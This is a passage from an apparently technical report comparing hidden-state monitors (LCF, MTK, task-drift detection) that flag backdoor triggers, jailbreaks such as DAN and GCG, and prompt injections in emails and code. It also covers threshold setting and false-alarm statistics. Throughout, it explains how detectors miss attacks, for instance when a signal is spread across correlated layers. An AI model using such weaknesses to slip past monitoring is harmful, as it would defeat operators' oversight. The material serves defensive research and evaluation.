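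2. For every number in a difference vector, it subtracts the average for clean prompts and divides by the standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's raw score.
3. It converts each raw score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that layer's average for clean prompts.
4. It combines the z-scores of all layers into one distance, D, and flags the prompt if D exceeds a threshold.

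The scaling in step 2 gives more weight to dimensions that barely change on clean prompts. Suppose one dimension has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has 10, and a new prompt moves them 0.5 and 5 away from their averages. The second movement is larger before scaling, but dividing each by its standard deviation gives 5 and 0.5, so the first becomes larger. Min and colleagues argue that attacks are easiest to see in these low-variance dimensions.

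Step 3 puts the layers' scores on a common scale. If a layer's raw score averages 64 on clean prompts with a standard deviation of 4, a prompt that scores 72 has a z-score of 2. A negative z-score means the layer deviates less than usual. The final distance counts both positive and negative z-scores, so LCF can also flag a prompt that the model processes unusually smoothly.

### Why correlations between layers matter

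The distance in step 4 is a Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far a set of readings lies from the average, taking into account how much each reading normally varies and how the readings normally vary together. If z is the list of z-scores and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix, the distance is:

D = √(zᵀ P z)

For two layers with z-scores a and b and a correlation of r, this becomes:

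D² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the scores at two neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.8 on clean prompts, so a high score at one usually comes with a high score at the other. The table compares the distance under this correlation with the distance if the scores were uncorrelated.

| z-scores | D if uncorrelated | D with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
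| 2 and −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |
| 3 and 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

With a threshold of 4, the monitor would flag the prompts in the last two rows. Neither layer is extreme in the middle row, but the two moved in opposite directions, although they normally move together. In the top row, both layers are high, which often happens on clean prompts, so the distance is smaller than it would be for uncorrelated layers.

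Min and colleagues write that a signal spread over several correlated layers produces a high score even if no single layer stands out. The example shows that this happens only when the signal breaks the usual pattern. An attack that raises all the layers together, as ordinary variation does, gets a lower score than it would if the monitor ignored correlations.

### Calibrating on 200 clean prompts

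The covariance matrix has 528 distinct values for 32 layers and 1,176 for 48 layers. Two hundred prompts are too few to estimate them all precisely, and inverting the matrix can magnify the errors. For example, if two layers happen to have a correlation of 0.99 in the sample, small deviations of 0.5 and −0.5 produce a distance of 7.1.

LCF reduces this problem with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one that has equal variances and no correlations. If the simpler matrix makes up 10% of the blend, the correlation in the example falls to 0.891 and the distance to 2.1. A formula calculates the proportions from the data, so the operator doesn't have to choose them.

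LCF sets its threshold by scoring each of the 200 prompts with a covariance matrix fitted to the other 199, because a prompt that helped to fit the matrix would look more normal than a new one. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed, but in the backdoor tests the monitor flagged 12% to 16% of clean prompts on average.

When a prompt exceeds the threshold, the server returns a fixed message instead of the model's answer. Otherwise, it returns the answer unchanged. The averages and standard deviations for Llama-3-8B take up about one megabyte (roughly 262,000 numbers). The monitor changed the speed of the two models that Min and colleagues timed by no more than 0.1%.

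### Results on backdoored models

The backdoor tests cover 56 tampered models, one for each combination of four base models, seven ways of planting a trigger and two planted behaviours. When triggered, a model either insults the user or refuses to answer a harmless question. The triggers include a rare word, an opening phrase, a particular sentence structure and archaic English. Without a defence, they worked at least 97% of the time on average for each base model.

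The table shows the share of triggered prompts that passed LCF and the share of clean prompts that it flagged.

| Base model | Triggered prompts passed, excluding corrupted models | Triggered prompts passed, all 14 models | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

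Min and colleagues exclude two corrupted models, in which the planted behaviour also appears on clean prompts. The two are the version of Llama-3-8B described earlier, where 77% of triggered prompts passed, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B, where 77.5% did. No single layer separated triggered from clean prompts well on either model, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.67. An average of 4.5% of triggered prompts passed across all 56 models, compared with 1.7% across the 54 without these two.

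Both corrupted models came from the same recipe, which uses several triggers and trains the model to insult users. The recipe also produced the worst result on Qwen2.5-7B, where 7% passed, but none passed on Gemma-2-9B. The failure recurred with this recipe on two of four base models, so it is probably not chance. However, ordinary testing might catch a model that insults people who typed no trigger, so an operator should read a sample of the model's answers to clean prompts before relying on LCF.

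CleanGen, another defence, runs a trusted copy of the model beside the suspect one and compares their token probabilities. It let through a smaller share of attacks than LCF on Llama-3-8B (1.3%), but a larger share on Qwen2.5-7B (3.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (12.3%). It also needs twice the memory and a clean model with a matching tokenizer, which an operator who downloaded a tampered model may not have.

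Fine-tuning the tampered models on 100 clean examples reduced attack success to 19.3% on Llama-3-8B but left it above 99% on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. LCF was therefore much more reliable than this fine-tuning, but it blocked about one clean prompt in seven.

### Watching one layer or all of them

Monitoring every layer protects against choosing the wrong one. Min and colleagues also tested a version that monitors only the third layer from the end. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version missed an average of 14.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 0.9% for the full monitor. For one backdoor, it missed 70% while the full monitor missed none, because the signal was in the middle of the network.

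Combining all the layers can also hide a strong signal in one of them. In one tampered Llama-3-8B, the full monitor missed 30% of triggered prompts, while the single-layer version missed only 0.5%. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. If 32 layers vary independently, D² averages 32 on clean prompts, and an alarm threshold of 42.6 would flag a tenth of them. An attack that shifts one layer by three standard deviations raises the average only to 41, so the monitor would catch fewer than half of these attacks. A monitor using only that layer, with the same false-positive rate, would catch about 91%.

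An operator with examples of the attack could find the right layer, but LCF is meant for operators who have none. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B's layer scores and tested on backdoor types missing from its training data missed 5.6% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.4% for LCF. Training on known backdoors therefore helped detect unfamiliar types.

Min and colleagues also report that the largest changes appear in early layers for jailbreaks, middle layers for injections and late layers for backdoors. They call this evidence preliminary, and there are many exceptions. The best layer for detecting backdoors on Llama-3-8B was most often in the middle third. Injected text in programming questions caused its largest changes in late layers on three of the four models. The pattern is therefore not a reliable basis for deciding which layers to skip.

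### Jailbreaks with and without a wrapper

For the jailbreak tests, Min and colleagues applied LCF to the untampered base models. DAN ("do anything now") is a prompt template that tells the model to play an AI without restrictions. A gentler template presents the request as a creative exercise, and GCG adds an optimised suffix. The control prompts are harmful requests with no template or suffix. The table shows the share of prompts that LCF flagged.

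| Model | DAN | Creative exercise | GCG | Harmful request only | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 62% | 65.5% | 27% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 65% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 94% | 99% | 61% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 22% |

The two template tests used only 50 prompts each. Prompts built on one template share much of their wording, so a 100% detection rate shows that LCF flags that template as unusual, but is weaker evidence that it would catch other role-play jailbreaks. The tests also included no harmless role-play. Asking the model to play a pirate might change the hidden states in a similar way, and an operator of a creative-writing service would need to measure how often this happens.

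Detection of GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B is poor, given that these attacks leave unreadable text in the prompt. A perplexity filter caught 98.6% of successful GCG attacks on Llama 2, with far fewer false alarms on ordinary instructions. The models and prompts differ, but access to hidden states does not guarantee better detection than a simple check of the text.

The control helps show whether LCF responds to the harmful request or to the wrapper (the template or suffix) added to it. On Llama-3-8B, LCF flagged 27% of the plain harmful requests and 13% of clean prompts, so most of its success against jailbreaks there must come from the wrapper. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of the plain requests, and adding a wrapper raised the rate by only seven or eight percentage points, so most of the jailbreaks would probably have triggered an alarm on that model without one.

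Min and colleagues interpret the higher rate on Qwen2.5-14B as a sign that larger models represent harmful content more distinctly. LLMScan, the supervised method they used for comparison, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the plain requests for all four models, so the information is present in the smaller models too. LCF extracts it less well than LLMScan, with an AUROC of 0.647 on Llama-3-8B and 0.937 on Qwen2.5-14B.

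LCF could be responding to a prompt's harmfulness or simply to its subject. The clean prompts were ordinary instructions, so the test cannot show whether LCF would also flag a nurse's question about a dangerous drug dose. The entropy signal that Nikolenko and colleagues studied looked excellent until they compared harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. LCF needs the same comparison before anyone can say it detects harmful intent.

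### Injected text and code

The injection tests used 100 emails and 100 programming questions from the BIPIA benchmark. Each item had three versions, one clean, one with an added text instruction and one with added malicious code. LCF flagged every text instruction on all four models in both settings. It also caught all the code in emails, but only 43% of the code in programming questions on Llama-3-8B.

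One programming question shows how the misses happen. On Llama-3-8B, the clean version scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Adding a text instruction raised the score to 16.47, but adding code lowered it to 3.65. The prompt with code looked more normal than the original, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught it. On that model, the version with malicious code scored higher than the clean one on 83 of the 100 questions.

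The injected text could trigger an alarm just by making the prompt longer. Min and colleagues compared the change in length with the change in score and found that longer additions raised the score less. This rules out a simple effect of length, but every injected prompt was still longer than its clean version. Adding a harmless paragraph to each email would show whether any unexpected addition raises the score.

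The printed examples are also easy to spot because they have a header that announces an instruction to the assistant. The header cannot fully explain the result, since the code that LCF missed on Llama-3-8B also had one, but the result does not show how well LCF would detect an instruction that reads like part of the email.

LCF needs a separate calibration for each kind of task, because Min and colleagues found that a baseline of general instructions does not transfer to email or programming. After recalibration on 80 clean items, the monitor flagged 13% to 19% of clean prompts. A company that uses one model for customer chat, email and coding would need three baselines and a reliable way to choose between them.

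Factual errors do not seem to produce a comparable signal in the hidden states. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, LCF's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was between 0.475 and 0.580 on three models, which is close to chance. The questions are ordinary prompts, and LCF finishes checking them before the model starts to answer.

### Ranking a prompt's neighbours

A detector that measures distance from an average does not show whether an unusual prompt is closer to known harmful requests or to known harmless ones. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The malicious references are plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. The benign ones include 200 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, to reduce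 false alarms on sensitive subjects.

The method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), is based on the observation that a jailbreak usually contains a harmful request and a wrapper that makes the model comply. The researchers expect the prompt's hidden states to resemble those of harmful requests at some layers and those of harmless requests at others, because the request and the wrapper have opposing effects.

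1. The operator runs the 1,600 reference prompts through the model and stores the hidden state of each prompt's last token at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, the detector sorts all the references at each layer from nearest to farthest.
3. It finds the ten nearest benign references and averages their positions in the sorted list.
4. It passes the averages for all layers to an anomaly detector trained on benign prompts.

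If the ten nearest references at a layer are all benign, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and their average position is 5.5. If 40 malicious references are closer than any benign one and the next ten are benign, those ten occupy positions 41 to 50 and their average position is 45.5. An ordinary prompt should have low averages at every layer, while a jailbreak should have high averages at some layers.

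The anomaly detector is an isolation forest of 500 decision trees. Each tree takes a sample of benign sequences, picks a layer and a cut-off value at random, and splits the sequences by whether their value at that layer is above or below the cut-off. It repeats this within each group. A new sequence follows the same cuts, and an unusual one tends to reach the end of a branch after fewer of them. The forest averages the number of cuts over all the trees, and a low average produces a high anomaly score.

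Ranks don't depend on the scale of the hidden states, so if every distance at a layer doubles, the order stays the same. But ranks don't show how far away the references are. A prompt unlike anything in the store can still have benign references as its nearest neighbours, and MTK would then treat it as normal. LCF could flag that prompt because it measures the size of the deviation.

MTK detects unusual combinations of ranks across layers. It does not model movement from one layer to the next, although the words "trajectory" and "kinetics" suggest that it does. Its isolation forest treats the layers as separate measurements, so shuffling them in the same way for every prompt would not change how the method works.

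### How well neighbour ranks detect jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on ten jailbreak methods, using 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts for each. The table shows MTK's average AUROC, its lowest and highest AUROC for any one method, and the best average among seven other detectors.

| Model | MTK average | Lowest | Highest | Best rival average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.961 | 0.848 |
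| Llama 3 8B | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.981 | 0.837 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.953 | 0.918 | 0.990 | 0.848 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.923 | 0.835 | 0.957 | 0.895 |

MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack, but its consistency is more impressive than its best scores. Its lowest AUROC was 0.835, on Vicuna, for an attack that combines a hand-written template with random search. GradSafe, another detector, which uses the model's gradients, reached 0.979 for one attack on Llama 2 but only 0.012 for another on Vicuna, where it ranked almost every benign prompt as more suspicious than the attacks.

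MTK caught 93% of GCG attacks in one test, with a false-positive rate of 5%. On Llama 3 8B, its AUROC for GCG was 0.981, compared with 0.864 for LCF. The two were tested on different prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but having examples of harmful requests probably helps. A version of MTK for models that also accept images had average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.924 on two models.

The researchers describe taking reference and test prompts partly from the same datasets, although they also state that the two sets come from different ones. AdvBench supplied some of the malicious references and the requests behind the test attacks, and OR-Bench supplied harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts for both the store and the tests. Leakage is therefore possible, because a test attack could contain a request already in the store or one very like it.

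This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers took all the malicious references from another collection, SafeRLHF, and the benign ones from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, the AUROC on Llama 2 was still 0.929. Replacing Dolly with UltraChat lowered it to 0.818, and the average over all the combinations they tried was 0.880. The choice of reference prompts can therefore matter as much as the choice of detector.

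Adding more than 800 reference prompts of each kind did not help either. Average AUROC on three attacks rose from 0.838 with 200 of each kind to 0.938 with 800. It then fell to 0.912 with 1,200 and 0.906 with 1,600, although Zhang and colleagues describe the larger sets as giving marginal gains.

MTK fits its detector without jailbreaks, but the researchers compared several settings by how well they detected jailbreaks, and the default of 800 references scored best. This makes MTK a hybrid of an anomaly detector and a classifier, as defined at the start of this report. An operator with different traffic would need a few attacks to check whether 800 references, ten neighbours and an isolation forest are still good choices.

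### Comparing the model before and after it reads a document

Prompt injection allows a more specific comparison, because the user's request and the outside text arrive separately. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) used this separation in an earlier detector, described in *Get my drift?*. They define task drift as a model departing from the user's instructions because of a document, and they measure it by comparing two readings of the hidden states.

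Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel review. The detector records the hidden state of the last token when the model has only the user's request, then again when it also has the review. If the review only describes the hotel, the model's task is still to write a summary. If the review tells the assistant to write a poem, the second hidden state may contain traces of both tasks. The detector subtracts the first state from the second and gives the difference to a classifier:

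difference = state(request and document) − state(request)

Both readings use a template that prompts the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The detector takes the hidden state before the model writes the list, so it doesn't depend on an honest answer. According to an appendix, the method may work without the template.

This reference is easier to obtain than the one in Sekar and colleagues' email detector, which needed a clean version of every email, because the operator always has the user's request. The comparison also adjusts to each new task. The operator must know which text came from the user and which came from outside, but most applications that retrieve documents record this.

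The classifier needs labelled examples. Abdelnabi and colleagues built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting another task into some of the paragraphs. The training set contained harmless insertions, such as trivia questions. The test set contained jailbreaks, malicious requests and coding tasks, none of which were in the training set. A linear classifier had an AUROC above 0.99 on all six models.

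This is stronger evidence than a random split of one set of attacks. The researchers also included longer documents in the test, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising that injected text is longer. But they built the training and test examples the same way, by placing a task inside a paragraph from a source such as Wikipedia. Those paragraphs rarely address the reader, whereas a real email may ask its recipient to confirm a date or open an attachment.

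The detector reacts to instructions whether or not they are harmful. Abdelnabi and colleagues intend this, because they think the model should never take instructions from a document. They found that a question phrased as a direct instruction triggered the detector, while the same question occurring naturally in a text did not. The signal became much weaker when they used the system prompt to tell the model to ignore instructions in the text. The weaker signal may be correct if the model does ignore them, but an operator should retest the detector after changing the system prompt.

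The rule suits a search assistant better than an agent that works through support tickets. If a user says, "Follow the steps in this ticket," the ticket is supposed to add tasks. The detector could then raise an alarm on a legitimate job, since drift as its developers define it does not necessarily mean the model has done anything wrong.

The near-perfect AUROC also came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) lists this method among defences with promising results, then describes a public challenge designed to make such tests harder. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant, knew which defences protected it, and could adapt their messages accordingly. The organisers strengthened the defences after the first phase and ran a second. A result on a fixed dataset cannot replace this kind of test for any of the hidden-state methods.

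### Data, access, cost and reference

| | LCF | MTK | Task drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | 200 clean prompts, or 80 in the injection tests | 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts | Many labelled examples with and without injected tasks |
| Model access | Hidden states at every layer | Hidden states at every layer | Hidden states at chosen layers, before and after the document |
| Added work per request | Almost none | Distances to 1,600 stored prompts at every layer | An extra reading of the request, and the template |
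| Reference | The average clean prompt | The nearest stored prompts | The same request without the document |
| Threats in the main tests | Backdoors, jailbreaks and injections | Jailbreaks | Injections |

None of the three requires changing the model's weights, but all need access that customers of a closed model do not have. LLMScan needs the same access and far more computation, taking 4.7 seconds per prompt for Qwen2.5-14B on a fast graphics processor.

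For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, MTK stores about 210 million numbers, or roughly 420 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Comparing a prompt with them still takes much less computation than running the model, and Zhang and colleagues found MTK to be among the faster detectors they timed. The task-drift method's template adds text that the model must process for both readings. If the template is omitted and the request comes before the document, a host could in principle take both readings from one pass, because later tokens do not affect earlier hidden states.

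The data requirements matter more when the model changes. LCF needs only 200 new passes through the model, and MTK needs 1,600. The task-drift classifier has to be retrained on new hidden states, though its dataset and tools are public. But a single task-drift classifier was tested on varied tasks, while LCF needed a new baseline even to move from email to programming.

LCF is the natural choice for a downloaded model of uncertain origin because it is the only one of the three with backdoor tests. For jailbreaks, MTK has the more consistent results, if its reference prompts resemble the operator's traffic. Task drift suits applications that read outside documents but should never follow instructions in them. An operator with the resources for two monitors could run LCF on every prompt and check for task drift only when a document arrives, but would have to measure their combined false-positive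 rate, since a benign request could trigger either monitor.

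## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

Every detector described so far produces a score, and the operator has to decide how high that score must be to raise an alarm. Setting this threshold takes seven steps.

1. Collect clean traffic from the deployment itself.
2. Split it by time and by user into three parts.
3. Fit the baseline on the first part.
4. Choose an alarm budget, which is the number of false alarms the operator can afford in a day.
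5. Set the threshold on the second part so that false alarms stay within the budget.
6. Measure the false-positive rate on the third part.
7. Measure it again after every change to the model, the product or the detector.

### Collecting and splitting clean traffic

A detector's error rates can be very different on different collections of prompts. Meta reported a detection rate of 71% with 1% false positives for PromptGuard, its small injection detector. *PromptShield* (2025) reports a detection rate of 22.8% with 2.9% false positives for the same detector on its own data, at the default threshold.

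Live traffic is unlabeled and may contain attacks. Nobody can read all of it, but the threshold depends only on the highest scores. With 100,000 requests and a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. A reviewer who reads the few hundred highest-scoring requests can find most of the attacks that would distort the threshold. The reviewer should remove only confirmed attacks, because also removing unusual but legitimate requests would make the threshold too low.

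Splitting by time matters because a detector always runs on traffic that is newer than its baseline. Splitting by user matters because one customer's script may send the same template thousands of times. If copies of it appear in all three parts, the final test results will look better than they should. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, similarly keeps every paraphrase of a prompt in the same part of its data.

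To split the data by both user and month, an operator can randomly assign users to three groups, then keep only the first group's requests from January, the second group's from February and the third group's from March. This discards about two-thirds of the data, but no user or month appears in more than one part.

The third part must not be used in any earlier decision. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors for agents, reports detection rates at 1% false positives. It sets each threshold on the same benign examples it uses for the test. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

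### A hundred attacks in a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, which is 49,995 false alarms. Its precision is 95 / 50,090, or 0.19%.

If a is the share of requests that are attacks, the general formula is:

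precision = (a × detection rate) / (a × detection rate + (1 − a) × false-positive rate)

The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and lowers the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Catching more attacks barely improves precision. At a 5% false-positive rate, a detector that caught all 100 attacks would have a precision of only 0.20%.

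Accuracy is an even worse guide when one outcome is rare. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate on this traffic. The same problem affects research on the LLMail-Inject challenge. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. A classifier that predicted every attack would fail would be more than 99% accurate but would miss all the successful ones.

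The right false-positive rate depends on what an alarm does. If analysts can read 200 alarms a day, the service in the example needs a rate of about 0.01%. If an alarm only sends the request to a second, slower check, 5% may be acceptable. If an alarm blocks the request, the detector with 5% false positives blocks about 526 legitimate requests for each attack it stops. That could be justified for an agent that can transfer money, but hardly for a recipe chatbot.

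Operators of agents should set the false-alarm budget per task, because false alarms add up across tool outputs as they do across the turns of a long conversation. *Passing the Test You Trained On* therefore also reports the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged output.

When several detectors run on the same traffic, their combined false alarms also have to fit within one budget. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, found that the false-positive rate of a group of detectors was nearly the sum of their individual rates, because different detectors tended to flag different harmless passages.

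### Three detectors with the same AUROC

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but usually makes the detector miss more attacks. The table above leaves out this tradeoff, and AUROC does not show how large it is. The three invented detectors below all have an AUROC of 0.99. Each threshold is set to allow 100 false alarms per million requests, a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| How the scores are distributed | Attacks caught out of 100 | Precision |
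|---|---|---|
| Attacks and legitimate inputs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width | 33 | 25% |
| 98% of attacks score above every legitimate input, and 2% score like ordinary inputs | 98 | 49% |
| 1% of legitimate inputs score above every attack, and the rest score below every attack | 0 | 0% |

The detector in the first row has a 95% detection rate at a 5% false positive rate, like the one in the central example. Moving its threshold to get a 0.01% false positive rate lowers the detection rate to 33%.

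In the third row, the 1% of legitimate inputs with very high scores amount to about 10,000 requests. They use up the whole alarm budget before the threshold is low enough to flag any attack. But they hardly affect AUROC, because each attack still scores higher than 99% of legitimate inputs.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separately evaluates how well a detector ranks attacks above benign prompts and how well it decides what to block within a limit on false positives. A buyer who sees only an AUROC should ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate the service can tolerate.

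### How many clean examples a claim needs

A detector that raises no alarms on a set of clean examples may still have a false-positive rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no alarms in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a detector raises no alarms on 200 clean examples, we can claim with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most 1.5%. Claiming a rate of at most 0.01% takes 30,000 clean examples without an alarm. If the test produces one false alarm, the upper limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of clean examples.

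Published tests are often much smaller than this. *PVDetector* (2026), which studies agents with a narrow assigned purpose, chooses thresholds that allow at most 1% false positives on 100 benign queries. One false alarm in 100 is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 4.7%, and zero would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3%. The paper correctly takes its final results from the remaining queries, but there are at most 400 per agent.

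Thirty thousand examples are enough to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is at most 0.01% only if its true rate is lower than that. A detector whose true rate is exactly 0.01% would raise three false alarms on average in this test, and would pass by raising none only about 5% of the time. A detector with a true rate of 0.001% would pass about 74% of the time.

The sample size also limits how precisely an operator can set a threshold. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n clean scores, the expected false-positive rate on new traffic is k / (n + 1). With 200 examples, even the highest score gives an expected rate of 0.5%, so the operator cannot reach a target of 0.01%. With 10,000 examples, the highest score gives an expected rate of 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is at least three times that. The tenth-highest of 100,000 scores gives the same expected rate with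 much less variation.

All these figures assume independent examples, but requests from the same user often resemble each other. Survey researchers correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of requests per user and r is the correlation between them. With 30,000 requests from 300 users and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is about 6. The sample is equivalent to roughly 5,000 independent requests and supports a limit of 0.06% rather than 0.01%.

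### Why the layerwise monitor overshot its target

Min and colleagues set their layerwise monitor, LCF, to a target false-positive rate of 10%, but the rate averaged 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests, depending on the model. They attribute the excess to random variation in a sample of only 200 calibration prompts.

This variation can be large. If the true rate is 10%, a test of 200 prompts has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. Setting the threshold on another 200 prompts adds an error of about the same size. The combined standard error is about 3 points, so a single result of 13% would be unremarkable.

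But random errors should fall on both sides of the 10% target. Of the 56 backdoored models, 53 had a false-positive rate above the target, one matched it and two were below it. The average was about 14.5%. If the tests shared clean prompts, the results would not be independent, because an unusually ordinary set of calibration prompts would raise all the rates together. Even then, the excess of 4.5 points is 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce an excess that large only about once in 15 attempts.

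A difference between the calibration and test prompts could also raise the false-positive rate, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. In each injection test, the calibration and test items came from the same collection, and the rate was still 13% to 19%.

The calibration method may be part of the cause. When LCF leaves out a prompt to score it, it recalculates only the covariance matrix. The averages and standard deviations from the earlier steps still include that prompt, so it looks slightly less anomalous than a new prompt would. For normally distributed values and 200 calibration prompts, a new prompt's raw score at a layer would be about 1% higher than a calibration prompt's. If raw scores averaged 64 with a standard deviation of 4, this would raise the false-positive rate at that layer from 10% to about 13%.

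This simplified calculation covers one layer, while LCF combines all layers. But it predicts an error in the direction that Min and colleagues observed, which random variation does not. An operator can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on prompts that were not used to fit the baseline.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic can hide a much higher rate on hard negatives, which are legitimate inputs that resemble attacks. The entropy signal failed on one such kind of input, harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

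Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on their neighbour-ranking detector, MTK, and seven others. Their hard negatives, which they call pseudo-malicious prompts, include a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods to look out for. They set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 ordinary prompts, then tested the detectors on 500 pseudo-malicious prompts and 500 GCG attacks. They also retrained the seven other detectors with pseudo-malicious prompts labelled as benign and repeated the test.

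| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Pseudo-malicious prompts flagged | Same, after retraining | Attacks caught | Same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% | 8% | 90% | 85% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 8% | 71% | 67% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 27% | 38% | 23% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 1% | 73% | 41% |
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 26% | 99% | 99% |
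| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 2% | 95% | 81% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | – | 95% | – |

SelfDefend, which uses a second language model as a judge, looks like the best detector in the first two columns but not in the third. If one in ten of a service's requests were harmless but sounded alarming, SelfDefend's overall false-positive rate would be 9.1%, and those requests would account for 60% of its false alarms. A charity that advises victims of abuse would receive a far higher share of such requests.

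Retraining on hard negatives lowered the false-positive rate on pseudo-malicious prompts for all seven detectors, but six of them also caught fewer attacks. SaP, which draws a boundary around safe hidden states, had little room to reduce its false positives, and its detection rate fell by 32 percentage points. SelfDefend was the only detector whose detection rate did not fall, though it still flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts. An operator who retrains a detector this way therefore has to measure its detection rate again.

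MTK's reference store already contained pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, which also supplied the test prompts, so the fair comparison is with the retrained competing methods. Two of those had as few false positives as MTK or fewer, but MTK stands out because it also caught 95% of the attacks.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding one word typical of attacks to a harmless input raised refusal rates by 40–50%, both in models trained to resist injection and in separate guard models. Comparable neutral words had no such effect.

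*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three such words. The false-positive rate of Granite, IBM's guard model, rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, raised no false alarms. The percentages imply 113 prompts in each group, so LLaDA-Guard's result supports a false-positive rate of at most about 0.9% on prompts of this type.

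### A benchmark where no threshold works

PIDS-Bench shows that a good score on ordinary data can reveal little about over-blocking. Shire and Kim tested several text classifiers on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects. They took 872 from public collections of instructions and conversations and wrote the other 600 to resemble injections.

The best classifier they trained was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a small language model. On ordinary test data it had an F1 score of 0.988, an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of 1.2%. But it flagged 31% of the benign security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those written for the benchmark. A second annotator, who did not know the first one's labels or the classifiers' decisions, checked a sample of 200 of these prompts. The two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199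 cases, so mislabelled attacks cannot explain the high false-positive rates.

Changing the threshold would not solve the problem. In one training run, the DeBERTa classifier confidently misclassified 32% of the harmless security-related prompts, giving them a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three classifiers and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging no more than 10% of the prompts from public collections. The lowest average flagging rate they could reach was 23%.

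Training on extra hard negatives eliminated nearly all false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the style of the extra examples. Shire and Kim did not test whether training on prompts from the same public collections would work better. Still, hard negatives from the operator's own users are a safer choice than invented ones.

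These rates come from prompts selected to be difficult, and Shire and Kim warn that the rates do not estimate false positives in live traffic. But even the 1.2% rate on ordinary prompts would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the classifier caught every one, only about 7.5% of its alerts would be correct.

The classifiers in PIDS-Bench read text instead of measuring drift, but a drift detector could have the same weakness because unusual, legitimate requests can also lie far from its baseline. An operator should keep a separate file of hard negatives, drawn from support tickets, complaints about blocked requests and the highest-scoring legitimate traffic. The operator should report the false-positive rate on this file alongside the overall rate, without averaging the two.

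### When the threshold stops fitting

A threshold fits the traffic and model of a particular period. Three kinds of change can make it inaccurate, and each produces a different pattern in the alarm log.

#### The traffic changes

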